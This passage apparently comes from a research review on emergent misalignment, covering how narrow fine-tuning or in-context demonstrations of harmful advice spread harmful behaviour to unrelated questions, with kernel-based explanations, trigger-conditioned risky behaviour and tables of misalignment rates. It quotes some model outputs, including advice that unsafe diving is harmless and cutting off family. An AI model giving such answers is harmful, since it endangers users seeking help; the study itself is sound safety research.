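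Bozoukov and colleagues got a similar result with insecure code. After training with a rank-1 adapter on one layer, a Qwen model described its own code as insecure in 85% of answers. With a trained steering vector instead of the adapter, it did so in 87%. The questions were about the model's code, so the results don't show that the same vector would produce hostile answers about loneliness.

The Trafalgar test has three limitations. The adapters were only on feed-forward blocks, so the training could not alter $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$, where a more selective change might have been possible. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the test would have given the same result if the adapter's vector had been a hundred times shorter on the Trafalgar passage than on the training text. Wang and colleagues also took absolute values, so the test could not distinguish a vector that pushed towards caution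 from one that pushed towards risk.

The trained steering vectors are even weaker evidence, because the researchers added them only at certain tokens. For the cities and the Python functions, they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name, so a question that never mentions City 12345 would get no vector. For the risk task, they added it only at the last token before the answer.

### A constant vector with conditional effects

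A vector can be present on every question without affecting every answer. In a fourth task, Gemma learned to choose the risky option if the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained a single steering vector for this and added it at the last token whether or not the trigger was present. The model still chose correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind.

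That seems impossible for a constant vector until one remembers the attention layers that come after it. Call the added vector $u$. Ignoring normalization, it changes the last token's query vector in a later layer by $W_Q u$, and so changes the score of the token at position $i$ by

$$\frac{(W_Q u)\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This can be large for the trigger's key and close to zero for every other key. The head then attends to the trigger when it is present, and the value vector there pushes the model towards risk. Wang and colleagues call their evidence for this preliminary, but it is quite direct. The trigger stopped working when they restored the original model's query vectors at the last token in all layers.

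Relevance gating can also happen inside a fine-tuned model, and the effect of fine-tuning can depend on what the model attends to in the prompt.

The effect can also depend on the question. Bozoukov and colleagues found that vectors for risky choices were nearly perpendicular to vectors for insecure code. When they used a vector from one task in the other, at most 22% of answers showed the relevant self-description.

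### General and narrow solutions

If fine-tuning does often add something close to a constant vector, there should be a reason why training produces that rather than a more selective change. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* compares the two kinds of solution. Fine-tuning on different harmful datasets led to the same linear representation of general misalignment, roughly a single direction in the model's activations. A separate direction for the narrow behaviour also existed, but the model learned it only when the researchers added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Such penalties typically increase the training loss as a model's predictions move away from its original ones.

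The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one and held up better when the researchers perturbed it. It also had more influence on pretraining text, so the direction presumably already affected the model's ordinary predictions. Fine-tuning would then only need to strengthen it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for a narrower solution without any penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training, and looked for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another run but behaved better elsewhere. With 200 or more test questions, the largest improvement in behavior elsewhere was between about 1.5 and 4 points out of 100, depending on the questions and the scoring. Ordinary training doesn't seem to find the narrow solution by chance, at least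 in this setup.

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of preventing unwanted generalization with a limited amount of data showing good behaviour. Simply mixing that data into the training set was not enough, and a plain KL penalty worked better than more sophisticated methods. They also found a consistent trade-off between alignment and capabilities.

The claim that the effects of weight changes spread because the changes act on every question doesn't easily explain the narrow solution, in which a model is harmful only in its training domain. That model also uses its changed weights on every question. It differs from a broadly harmful model because training changed its weights in a different way, and the architecture doesn't determine which change training makes.

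### Training also weights examples by similarity

A more general objection starts from the mathematics of a single training step. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be one number that the model produces for input $x$, such as the log-odds of a reckless reply, and let $\theta$ stand for all the weights. A step of gradient descent on examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\chi_i\,\nabla f(x_i;\theta)$$

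Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\chi_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example $i$. It is negative if the output should be higher. The gradient $\nabla f$ records how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. If the step is small, the output on a new input $x$ changes by approximately $\nabla f(x;\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta$, which gives

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\chi_i\,K(x,x_i), \qquad K(x,x_i) = \nabla f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla f(x_i;\theta)$$

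*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) uses the one-example version of this formula to study language models. The kernel $K$ is large when the weight changes that raise the output on one input also raise it on the other. If the two gradients are at right angles, training on one input does not change the output on the other. The effect of fine-tuning is a sum over the training examples, weighted by similarity, much as in kernel regression but without the division by the total weight.

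A model with three weights illustrates how training on one topic can affect the output on another. Suppose $f(x) = w\cdot x$, so that the gradient with respect to $w$ is $x$ and the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs. The first feature is 1 for questions about money, the second is 1 for questions about loneliness, and the third is 1 for every request for advice. A request for advice about money is $(1,0,1)$, and one about loneliness is $(0,1,1)$. Training on the money question moves the weights from $(0,0,0)$ to, say, $(0.1,0,0.1)$. This raises the output by 0.2 on the money question and by 0.1 on the loneliness question.

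The spread is half, and all of it comes from the third feature, because the weight for loneliness hasn't changed. If the inputs had only their topic features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, no amount of training on money would affect the loneliness question. If each topic had nine features of its own and the two shared one, the spread would be a tenth.

This small model also gives a possible reason for the advantage of general solutions. If training continues until the output on the money question is 1, the weights end up at $(0.5,0,0.5)$, a change of length 0.71. A purely narrow solution is $(1,0,0)$, a change of length 1. A narrow change of length 0.71 would get only 71% of the way to the target, so its loss would be higher. The general solution needs a smaller change because it uses both of the features that the training questions have.

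Now suppose the training also requires the output on the loneliness question to stay at 0. The weights then settle at about $(0.67,-0.33,0.33)$, a change of length 0.82. The output on the money question is still 1, but a question on a third topic, which was not in the training, now gets 0.33 instead of 0.5. Protecting one distant topic partly protects the others because it reduces the weight on the feature they all share.

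### One direction, unequal lengths

For a single layer, a related result holds over the whole of training. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, took up an observation from the 1960s. Each step of gradient descent adds to a weight matrix the product of an error signal $e_t$ and the input $x_t$ that the layer was receiving at the time. After $T$ training inputs, the layer's output on a new input is

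$$Wx = W_0x + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t\cdot x)\,e_t$$

where $W_0$ is the matrix before training. This is attention without the softmax, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values and the new input as the query vector. Irie and colleagues point out that if $x$ is at right angles to every training input, the result is $W_0x$, and training has made no difference.

The formula also fits the Trafalgar result. If all the training examples call for the same correction, toward more reckless answers, their error signals point in roughly the same direction, and so does the sum for nearly any input. The question mainly affects the sum's length, which depends on the dot products $x_t\cdot x$. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) derives a similar sum for a network's internal features after one small step, again with a kernel that multiplies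 each example's error.

An adapter could therefore add vectors in the same direction on training text and on text about a sea battle, yet have a much larger effect on the training text. The cosine similarities that Wang and colleagues measured can't rule this out. Measuring the vectors' lengths on a range of topics would help.

### Limits of the gradient formula

The formula for a whole network is an approximation, and long training can make it inaccurate. Malladi and colleagues set out two conditions for using one fixed kernel throughout training: the output must respond almost linearly to the weight changes, and the gradients must stay close to their values before training. On 14 language tasks, these conditions often, but not always, held when the researchers phrased the task as filling in a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig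 and colleagues, 2026) showed that penalizing distance from the original weights keeps training close to the linear approximation. The paper's bound on the error grows with training time, and too strong a penalty makes the fine-tuned model worse. None of these tests involved emergent misalignment.

Developers also seldom use plain gradient descent. The usual method, Adam, rescales each weight's gradient, and early in training its steps depend on little more than the gradient's sign. Malladi and colleagues derived the corresponding kernel:

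$$K(x,x_i) = \nabla f(x)\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla f(x_i)\big)$$

Sign-based updates like Adam's can widen the reach of training. Suppose two questions share only a faint feature, with feature vectors $(1,0,0.1)$ and $(0,1,0.1)$. A plain gradient descent step on the first question changes the output on the second by about 1% as much as on the first. A sign-based step moves the weight on the faint feature as far as the weight on the first question's main feature, which raises the figure to 9%. Training on one topic may therefore affect a barely related topic more under Adam than the dot product of their features suggests.

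### The same inner product in attention

Demonstrations can have exactly this kind of effect without any change in the weights. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proves that one head of linear attention (attention without the softmax) can reproduce a step of gradient descent on the demonstrations. In the simplest case, the model starts with all weights at zero and takes one step on squared errors. Its prediction for $x$ is then

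$$\hat{y} = \eta\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

A linear attention head with keys $x_i$, values $\eta y_i$ and query vector $x$ computes the same sum as training. A demonstration at $(1,0,1)$ affects a query at $(0,1,1)$ half as much as it affects a query at $(1,0,1)$, and the same is true of a training example. Training and prompting reach equally far in this case, so the difference between changing weights and attending to a prompt can't by itself explain why one reaches further.

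Real attention differs from linear attention in ways that partly support the original explanation. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) treats linear attention as a simplified version of softmax attention and shows that a softmax layer corresponds to training on transformed features. If the scores are the dot products 2 and 1 from the example, taking exponentials makes the ratio of the weights 1 to 0.37 instead of 1 to 0.5. If training enlarges the query and key matrices enough to multiply the scores by 4, the ratio becomes 1 to 0.018. The linear kernel's ratio stays at 1 to 0.5 however large those matrices are. So softmax attention can learn to cut off distant topics much more sharply than the linear kernel does.

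A head's attention weights also sum to one. Once the demonstrations have 90% of a head's attention, a thousand more can add at most 10 percentage points. Training steps don't divide a fixed total, and their effects accumulate. Suppose a reckless reply starts with log-odds of −4 on every question, and training on money questions shifts the log-odds half as much on loneliness questions as on money questions.

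| Shift on money | Reckless on money | Shift on loneliness | Reckless on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 73.1% | 2.5 | 18.2% |
| 8 | 98.2% | 4 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 5 | 73.1% |

The relative similarity of the two topics is the same in every row, yet the training appears to have hardly spread at a shift of 2 and to have spread almost everywhere at a shift of 10. The steps get smaller as the model approaches certainty on the training examples, but with the usual loss they don't reach zero.

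That would help explain why 500 examples of insecure code had little effect and 6,000 had a large one. But accumulation can't be all that matters, because Betley and colleagues report that larger datasets increased misalignment in their experiments while extra passes over the same data did not. Perhaps more varied examples make it harder for the model to rely on features of individual ones.

### How evenly fine-tuning spreads

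If similarity matters in training, a fine-tuned model should behave worse on questions that resemble its training data. Betley and colleagues had already seen this, for example when they asked for answers in Python. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured the effect on 822 user questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the original model's internal vector for each question and how far that vector was from the average vector of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they had another model score the answers for harm.

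Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73. It was only −0.07 for the original models, so most of this pattern came from the training. The −0.73 figure makes the relationship look stronger than it is for individual questions, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. Distance was also confounded with how open-ended a question was for the three sets of bad advice, but not for insecure code.

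Li and colleagues then changed the format of training sets but kept the content. Bad medical advice became code that returned the same bad advice, and insecure code became answers to people asking for advice. On average, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. A similarity-based account would predict this, since the test questions looked more like requests for advice than like programming tasks.

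The same study found that, with eight demonstrations of evil answers to general questions in the prompt, harm tended to rise with a question's distance from the insecure-code training set. The correlation was +0.43, against −0.75 for fine-tuned models. But the prompt didn't include that training set, and questions far from code may well be close to the general questions in the demonstrations. The result therefore gives no reason to think that demonstrations have more effect on distant topics.

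Mixing good examples into the training data can make a fine-tuned model's behaviour much more dependent on context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. The subject of the question determined whether the effects of training appeared, as relevance gating predicts for demonstrations.

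When GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat, under 0.4% of its answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. A system prompt that asked for answers in a code template raised this to 22.3%. Even with 90% insecure code, the rate without the template stayed below 0.4%. The other 10% of the data apparently had the same effect on GPT-4o as protecting the loneliness question had in the three-weight model. But when Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, cues from programming could still bring the misalignment back.

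The internal changes are uneven too. Zhang and colleagues compared how fine-tuning shifted a model's internal vectors on training prompts and on test prompts. They could reconstruct the test shifts from the average training shift and the 128 main directions in which the training shifts varied, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. In the middle of the network, the reconstruction was better for test prompts that had resembled the training prompts before fine-tuning. This pattern is looser than the single direction in the Trafalgar test, as one would expect if fine-tuning on harmful advice does more than add a constant vector.

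### The context of training

Developers often fine-tune a model with a fixed system prompt, an instruction that comes before every question. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects how widely the model applies what it learns. They taught two small models four behaviours, including praising the user before solving a problem and working the word "goblin" into every answer. They used 15 system prompts for each behaviour, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. They called a behaviour narrow if it was much more common under its training prompt than under the others.

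Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and more local personas that particular prompts bring out. The effects of training should spread if it changes the default persona and stay local if it changes a local one. To test this, they measured, before any fine-tuning, how far each system prompt moved the model's average internal vector from its usual position. The greater the distance, the narrower the learned behaviour was, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

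The researchers also changed the distance deliberately. In one case, they first used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. Then they taught it to cheat on coding tests under the same prompt. Without the first stage, the model cheated 18.5 percentage points more often under the playful prompt than under others. Adding that stage eliminated the gap.

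After Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it also mentioned them in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. When a KL penalty kept its answers without a system prompt close to the original ones, that figure fell to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. As in the three-weight model, the penalty also protected contexts it didn't cover.

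Narrow behaviours depended on the tokens of the system prompt. When Zhao and colleagues restored the original model's internal vectors at those tokens, much of the goblin habit went away in the models where it was narrow. In the model where it had spread most widely, the habit depended on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is there under every prompt. A system prompt can influence a later answer only through attention, so the narrow habits must have relied on attention to it. But these results concern the instructions around a question and don't show how far a behaviour spreads from one subject to another under the same instructions.

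### Which layers change

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked at subjects directly. They trained five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports and tested them on subjects such as cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate on another subject, then

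$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches rates near 0% and 100%, much as log-odds do. A slope $\beta$ below 1 means unsafe answers increase more slowly on the other subject. The invented table of reckless replies follows such a line in log-odds, with a slope of one half.

For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted different models, learning rates and lengths of training. One of the five models, Falcon Mamba, has no attention layers, so attention isn't necessary for this pattern. The line fitted some models less well than others. When the models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, OLMo 3 7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

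Changing the adapter's rank or adding a penalty on large weights barely altered the slope, but the choice of which layers to train mattered more. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last layers gave the lower slope for all ten pairs of subjects, so a model could learn to give unsafe medical advice with less effect on other subjects.

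The gradient kernel allows for such an effect because it counts only the weights that training can change. If the early layers represent two subjects more similarly than the late layers do, restricting training to the late layers will reduce the spread. But nobody has shown that this is the reason, and two other results make it less obvious. When steering vectors were added one layer at a time, the slope did not consistently decline with depth. For flattery, unlike unsafe advice, the choice of layers made almost no difference. Models trained to flatter users who asked about law did so nearly as often when users asked about finance, security or sports.

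## Do narrow demonstrations change answers to unrelated questions?

Fine-tuning a model on bad behavior in one subject can make it behave badly in others, though the effect is uneven. Two studies published in 2026 found a similar effect from demonstrations. When the prompt contained bad advice on one subject, some models also gave bad advice when asked about another. Early evidence had suggested that demonstrations had no such effect, but it came from a single attempt with insecure code.

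### Sixteen examples before an unrelated question

Afonin and colleagues tested eleven models from Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen families. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations of bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, followed by one of 48 general questions on topics ranging from hangovers to who should control AI. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored at least 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

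The researchers left out questions on the same subject as the demonstrations. This removed four of the 48 questions for finance, seven for medicine and two, both about diving, for sports. When the prompt contained no demonstrations, they found only one misaligned answer. It was Gemini 3 Pro's advice on keeping a neighbour off a lawn, which on inspection was merely unfriendly.

They also tried 16 false but harmless demonstrations, such as the claim that London gets much more rain than New York. These came from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after each kind of demonstration, with the three kinds of bad advice averaged.

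| Model | After bad advice | After harmless falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.5 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9 | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0.0 | 0.0 |

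Some models show the effect, while in others it is tiny or absent. Larger models tended to be more susceptible. In nine comparisons between models of the same family, the larger model showed the effect at a clearly higher rate in five and a clearly lower rate in one.

Afonin and colleagues split the results by subject only for four models, with 64 demonstrations instead of 16. These figures are also percentages.

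| Demonstrations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3 Next 80B | Qwen3 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Extreme sports | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Financial advice | 0 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Insecure code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No subject was consistently the most harmful, and with rates this low, some of the differences between subjects may be chance. Insecure code again produced no misalignment, but it affected the answer to at least one unrelated question. When a user asked for help with a hangover, Qwen3 Max replied with Python code for a web application. This didn't count as misalignment because the judge had a separate category for stray code, but a gate that kept out irrelevant demonstrations would have prevented it.

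The subject matter of the advice sometimes carried over along with its recklessness. After 1,024 financial demonstrations, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered a question about humanity's worst traits by proposing to merge all human minds into one network, which it called "the ultimate high-risk, high-reward investment in our species' future". This is a single, selected answer, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it fits poorly with the suggestion that only the manner of the demonstrations, and not their content, affects answers to distant questions.

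When the demonstrations were harmless falsehoods, both models gave misaligned answers more often as the number of demonstrations increased from 2 to 32. The rate rose more steeply for Gemini 3 Pro than for Kimi K2 Thinking, and Gemini gave some misaligned answers after only two demonstrations.

Mixing in true answers lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate by a surprisingly large amount. The rate was 24.2% when all 16 answers were false, 7.9% when three-quarters were false, and 1.6% when half were. If each false answer contributed equally, the rate with half false should have been about 12%. The true and false answers came from the same collection, so swapping them barely changed the topical distance. A model that uses the answers as evidence about the speaker would behave roughly this way, because each true answer is evidence against the speaker being unreliable.

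### The same advice as demonstrations and as documents

In a 2026 study of harmful content, Liu and colleagues asked whether bad advice has this effect just by appearing in a prompt. They gave the model the same eight harmful answers either as demonstrations, with each answer following its original question, or as documents, with the questions removed and the answers reproduced word for word as excerpts to consult.

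The experiment used ten sets of eight answers about money and ten sets of eight about extreme sports. Each set was followed by 64 general questions, giving 640 answers per condition. The main model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers using the same cut-offs as Afonin and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Advice | Questions | After demonstrations | After documents |
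|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | all 64 | 30.6 | 0.6 |
| Finance | 35 strictly unrelated | 28.6 | 1.1 |
| Extreme sports | all 64 | 32.3 | 0.8 |
| Extreme sports | 35 strictly unrelated | 31.4 | 1.4 |

Across all 64 questions, the gap between demonstrations and documents was 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. It was positive for all twenty sets but ranged from 11 to 44 points, so the choice of examples mattered a good deal. People also rated a sample of 320 answers without knowing which condition each came from. They judged 31.3% of answers misaligned after the financial demonstrations and none after the financial documents. For sports, the figures were 26.3% and 1.3%.

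One question, from someone who feels isolated after moving abroad, closely resembles the lonely newcomer's. After demonstrations of harmful advice, Gemini recommended cutting off all communication with friends and family back home. When the same advice appeared in documents instead, Gemini reassured the person that such feelings are normal and suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

The document condition shows that text can be available to a model without changing how it behaves. Both prompts contained the full text of the harmful answers, and the answers were equally far in subject from the question, so topical distance can't explain the gap.

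Gating by format might explain why the demonstrations had an effect and the documents did not. An attention head that matches headings would match sixteen in a set of eight demonstrations, one for each question and answer, and none in the documents. Liu and colleagues ran two controls that make this explanation less likely. Both used one set of financial advice and two answers per question. The first kept the question-and-answer layout but presented the pairs as negative examples or as reports about other people, and the rate fell from 37.5% to 0% and 0.8%, respectively. The second kept the documents but added an instruction to follow their example, and the rate rose from 0% to 68%.

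The same instruction had no effect when the documents contained sound advice, so it doesn't cause misalignment by itself. It must have led the model to use harmful content already in the documents. Gating could still explain this if the instruction changed the query vectors and so drew more attention to the documents, but then the gate would depend on what the model is supposed to do with the text rather than on the text's subject.

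The model may also attend heavily to the documents in both cases, just as a person can read a bad financial column closely and still give a friend sensible advice.

### Who appears to have said it

Liu and colleagues also put the harmful answers into a real conversation history, as the assistant's own earlier replies. One would expect this to have at least as much effect as demonstrations in a single message, since the model now seems to have given the advice itself. It had much less. With a neutral final message, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time after the financial replies and 1.0% after the sports ones. On the same 35 questions, ordinary demonstrations had produced 57.1% and 67.6%. The figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is far too big to ignore. (These 35 questions are not the strictly unrelated ones. They come from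 a collection designed to bring out bad traits, which is why the rates are so high.)

An instruction to continue in the same way restored the effect, raising the rates to 52.4% and 45.7%. It worked about equally well on Gemini when the harmful answers came from a software tool instead of the assistant. But with the instruction, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time after the assistant's financial replies and only 1.0% of the time after the same text from a tool.

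A simple version of the persona account doesn't easily explain why the assistant's own replies have a weak effect, since they ought to be excellent evidence about its character. Perhaps chat training teaches a model to treat each new user message as a fresh request, while an unbroken list of examples leads it to write the next item. Li and colleagues found that the effect of fine-tuning also varies with the format of the training data, so a strong dependence on format doesn't distinguish prompting from fine-tuning.

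### Why the small decline matters

Afonin and colleagues removed only questions on the same subject as the demonstrations. After demonstrations of financial advice, they still asked about a child with a peanut allergy, although recklessness about health is not so different from recklessness about money. Liu and colleagues used a stricter list of 35 questions, which leaves out everything that touches on money, physical danger, health, crime or a person in acute difficulty. Its topics include wishes, philosophy and creative writing.

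By subtraction, the rate on the other 29 questions was about 33% for both kinds of advice. The rate on strictly unrelated questions was therefore about four points lower for finance and two points lower for sports.

A gate that depended on topic should have produced a much larger fall. If we use 0.6%, the rate after financial documents, as the chance of a misaligned answer when the advice has no influence, then the demonstrations raised the log-odds from −5.1 to −0.7 (a rate of 33%), a shift of 4.4. If the shift is proportional to the demonstration share, halving the share would halve the shift and give a rate of about 5%. The observed rate was 28.6%, which corresponds to a shift of about 4.2, or 95% of the original. This calculation treats all the questions as alike and assumes a simple relation between attention and log-odds, but modest changes to those assumptions would not raise the predicted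 rate from 5% to 28.6%.

The comparison has a weakness, though, because Liu and colleagues used the same list of exclusions for both kinds of advice. Many of the 29 questions therefore aren't about finance either, and some concern scuba diving or medicine. The data can't rule out a much stronger effect on questions about money that falls sharply just outside the subject and changes little after that. Even then, demonstrations about money would be causing misaligned answers to more than a quarter of the questions on distant subjects, and relevance gating was supposed to explain why that doesn't happen.

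The effect also varied by question. The demonstrations increased misalignment on 21 of the 35 unrelated questions for finance and 22 for sports. Some of the others may be hard to answer badly in a coherent way. Several of the 35 are near-copies of each other, but when Liu and colleagues grouped the questions into 16 families and weighted each family equally, the gap between demonstrations and documents was still 27.9 points for finance and 27.0 for sports.

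Attention could still be selecting demonstrations by something other than topic, such as format, but that wouldn't prevent financial demonstrations from affecting the answer to a question about loneliness.

Evidence from harmless behaviour also suggests that much of a demonstration's effect doesn't depend on the query. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, measured how demonstrations changed a model's activations, averaged over many queries. For traits such as talking like a pirate, adding only this average change to the activations for new queries reproduced 64% of the demonstrations' effect, and subtracting it removed the effect entirely.

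### Models and prompts that show little effect

Liu and colleagues found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5 in a small screening test with 32 answers per condition. If the true rate of misaligned answers were 5% and the answers were independent, such a test would still find none about one time in five. These models are clearly much less susceptible than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached 40.6% in the same screening, but the test could have missed a weak effect.

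More extensive tests found intermediate effects. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after financial demonstrations. Kimi K2.5 did so only 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% after documents, but false beliefs raised its rate to 6.2%.

Most of the open-weight models hardly changed, even with far more examples. Four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and two Mistral models stayed below 3% in every condition, including conditions with 64 or 128 demonstrations. The notable exception was Qwen3-32B, which reached 9.6% with 128 pieces of sports advice. The same advice in documents gave 7.7%, so presentation made little difference there.

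More demonstrations didn't always raise the rate either. With a single set of financial advice, Gemini's rate was about 40% with two, four or eight demonstrations, then fell to 27.4% with 16, 9.4% with 32 and 7.8% with 64. At fixed attention scores, the demonstrations' share of attention grows with their number, so from the softmax alone we would expect the rate to rise. Liu and colleagues observed more refusals with the longer prompts, but they used only one set of demonstrations, so they can't separate the effect of the number of demonstrations from that of their content or the prompt's length.

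The rate for false beliefs did not collapse in the same way. It was 3.3% with two demonstrations, between about 14% and 17% with 4 to 32, and 12.7% with 64. This may reconcile the result with the increase Afonin and colleagues found, since they also used harmless falsehoods. A long run of reckless financial advice is easier to recognize as harmful than a long run of mistakes about London's weather.

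The best evidence in these studies that topic limits how far examples reach comes from retrieval, where a search program fetches documents to put in the prompt. Liu and colleagues built a collection of documents, half harmful and half sound, and gave Gemini the eight that best matched each question. When the documents were presented as evidence, Gemini gave unsafe answers on their own subject 1.0% of the time for finance and 2.6% for sports. With an instruction to follow the documents' example, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%.

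On the 64 general questions, the same instruction produced misalignment in only 4.5% of coherent answers after financial documents, not significantly different from the 0% in the neutral condition. A topical gate would explain the fall from 18.8% to 4.5%, but other factors could too. Only 26% of the documents fetched for the finance questions were harmful, and in the other study, mixtures of good and bad examples also had little effect on distant questions. The coherence rule also removed 102 of the 256 general answers. In sports, where 46% of the fetched documents were harmful, 11 of 22 coherent answers to general questions were misaligned, nearly the same proportion as for on-topic questions, but so few answers are weak evidence at most.

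Comparisons between the two studies need more caution than comparisons within either one. Domingues and colleagues point out that the measured rate of misalignment depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores, and that most studies use a small set of questions. The two studies used the same cut-offs but different judges and questions, so the difference between Gemini 3 Pro's 21.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 30.6% is not reliable evidence about the models.

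### Safety training, refusal and instruction following

A model may answer an unrelated question normally because attention kept irrelevant demonstrations from influencing the answer, or because safety training made it resist bad advice that it had fully taken into account. The rate of misaligned answers is low in both cases. To tell these explanations apart, one can change how readily the model follows the demonstrations while keeping their topic the same.

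Afonin and colleagues added an instruction to the prompts with harmless falsehoods, telling the model to prioritise either safety or the context. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 24.2% to 1.2% with the safety instruction and rose to 41.2% with the context instruction. Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking went from a few per cent to zero with the safety instruction and to 15.1% with the context one, and Kimi K2 Thinking went from 3.8% to zero and 7.5% respectively. Grok 4's rate fell from 7.7% to 4.1% with the safety instruction but barely changed, at 7.3%, with the context instruction.

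The demonstrations and questions were the same in all three conditions, so Gemini's 1.2% can't be explained by the falsehoods being too remote from the questions to influence the answers. It seems more likely that the model detected the pattern and the instruction changed whether the model followed it. In another model with a low rate, safety training might have the same effect as the instruction, but permanently instead of for one prompt.

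The models' written reasoning supports this. Afonin and colleagues examined 264 reasoning traces that ended in misaligned answers, and 67% mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. In one example, a user planned to go diving without any training. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning compared giving safe advice with continuing the pattern of incorrect answers, and concluded that warnings would break the pattern. Its answer said that nothing bad would happen.

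Written reasoning might also give the demonstrations another way to influence the answer. Once the model has described the pattern in its reasoning, it can attend to that description instead of to the distant examples. But the effect doesn't require written reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash gave misaligned answers 12.8% of the time with reasoning switched off and 15.9% with it on, a difference within the margin of error.

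Most of the open-weight models in the second study refused or became incoherent after long runs of reckless advice, and both outcomes count as zero misalignment. But if a model would normally help someone who feels lonely, and refuses after reading 64 pieces of bad financial advice, the advice has changed its answer to an unrelated question. For these models, a rate of zero is therefore no evidence that attention excluded the demonstrations, and may hide a strong influence. The zero rate probably doesn't mean that open-weight models are immune in general either, since Berczi and colleagues found a large shift in a Llama model after examples that contained nothing harmful.

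Instruction following is the alternative explanation that best fits the positive results. A list of questions and answers with the last answer missing is in effect a request for another answer of the same kind. The model may comply without taking on the character of a reckless adviser, much as an actor reads a villain's lines. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following predicts their main pattern, that following harmful examples leads to harm while following safe ones doesn't. It also explains why documents and negative examples had almost no effect, and why larger models, which are usually better at inferring the task from a prompt, tended to be more susceptible.

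But relevance gating has the same problem under this alternative. To continue a pattern on a question about loneliness, the model has to get information about the pattern from demonstrations about money, and it can only do that through attention. This explanation differs from persona inference in what the model concludes from the demonstrations, but both assume that the conclusion applies to distant questions.

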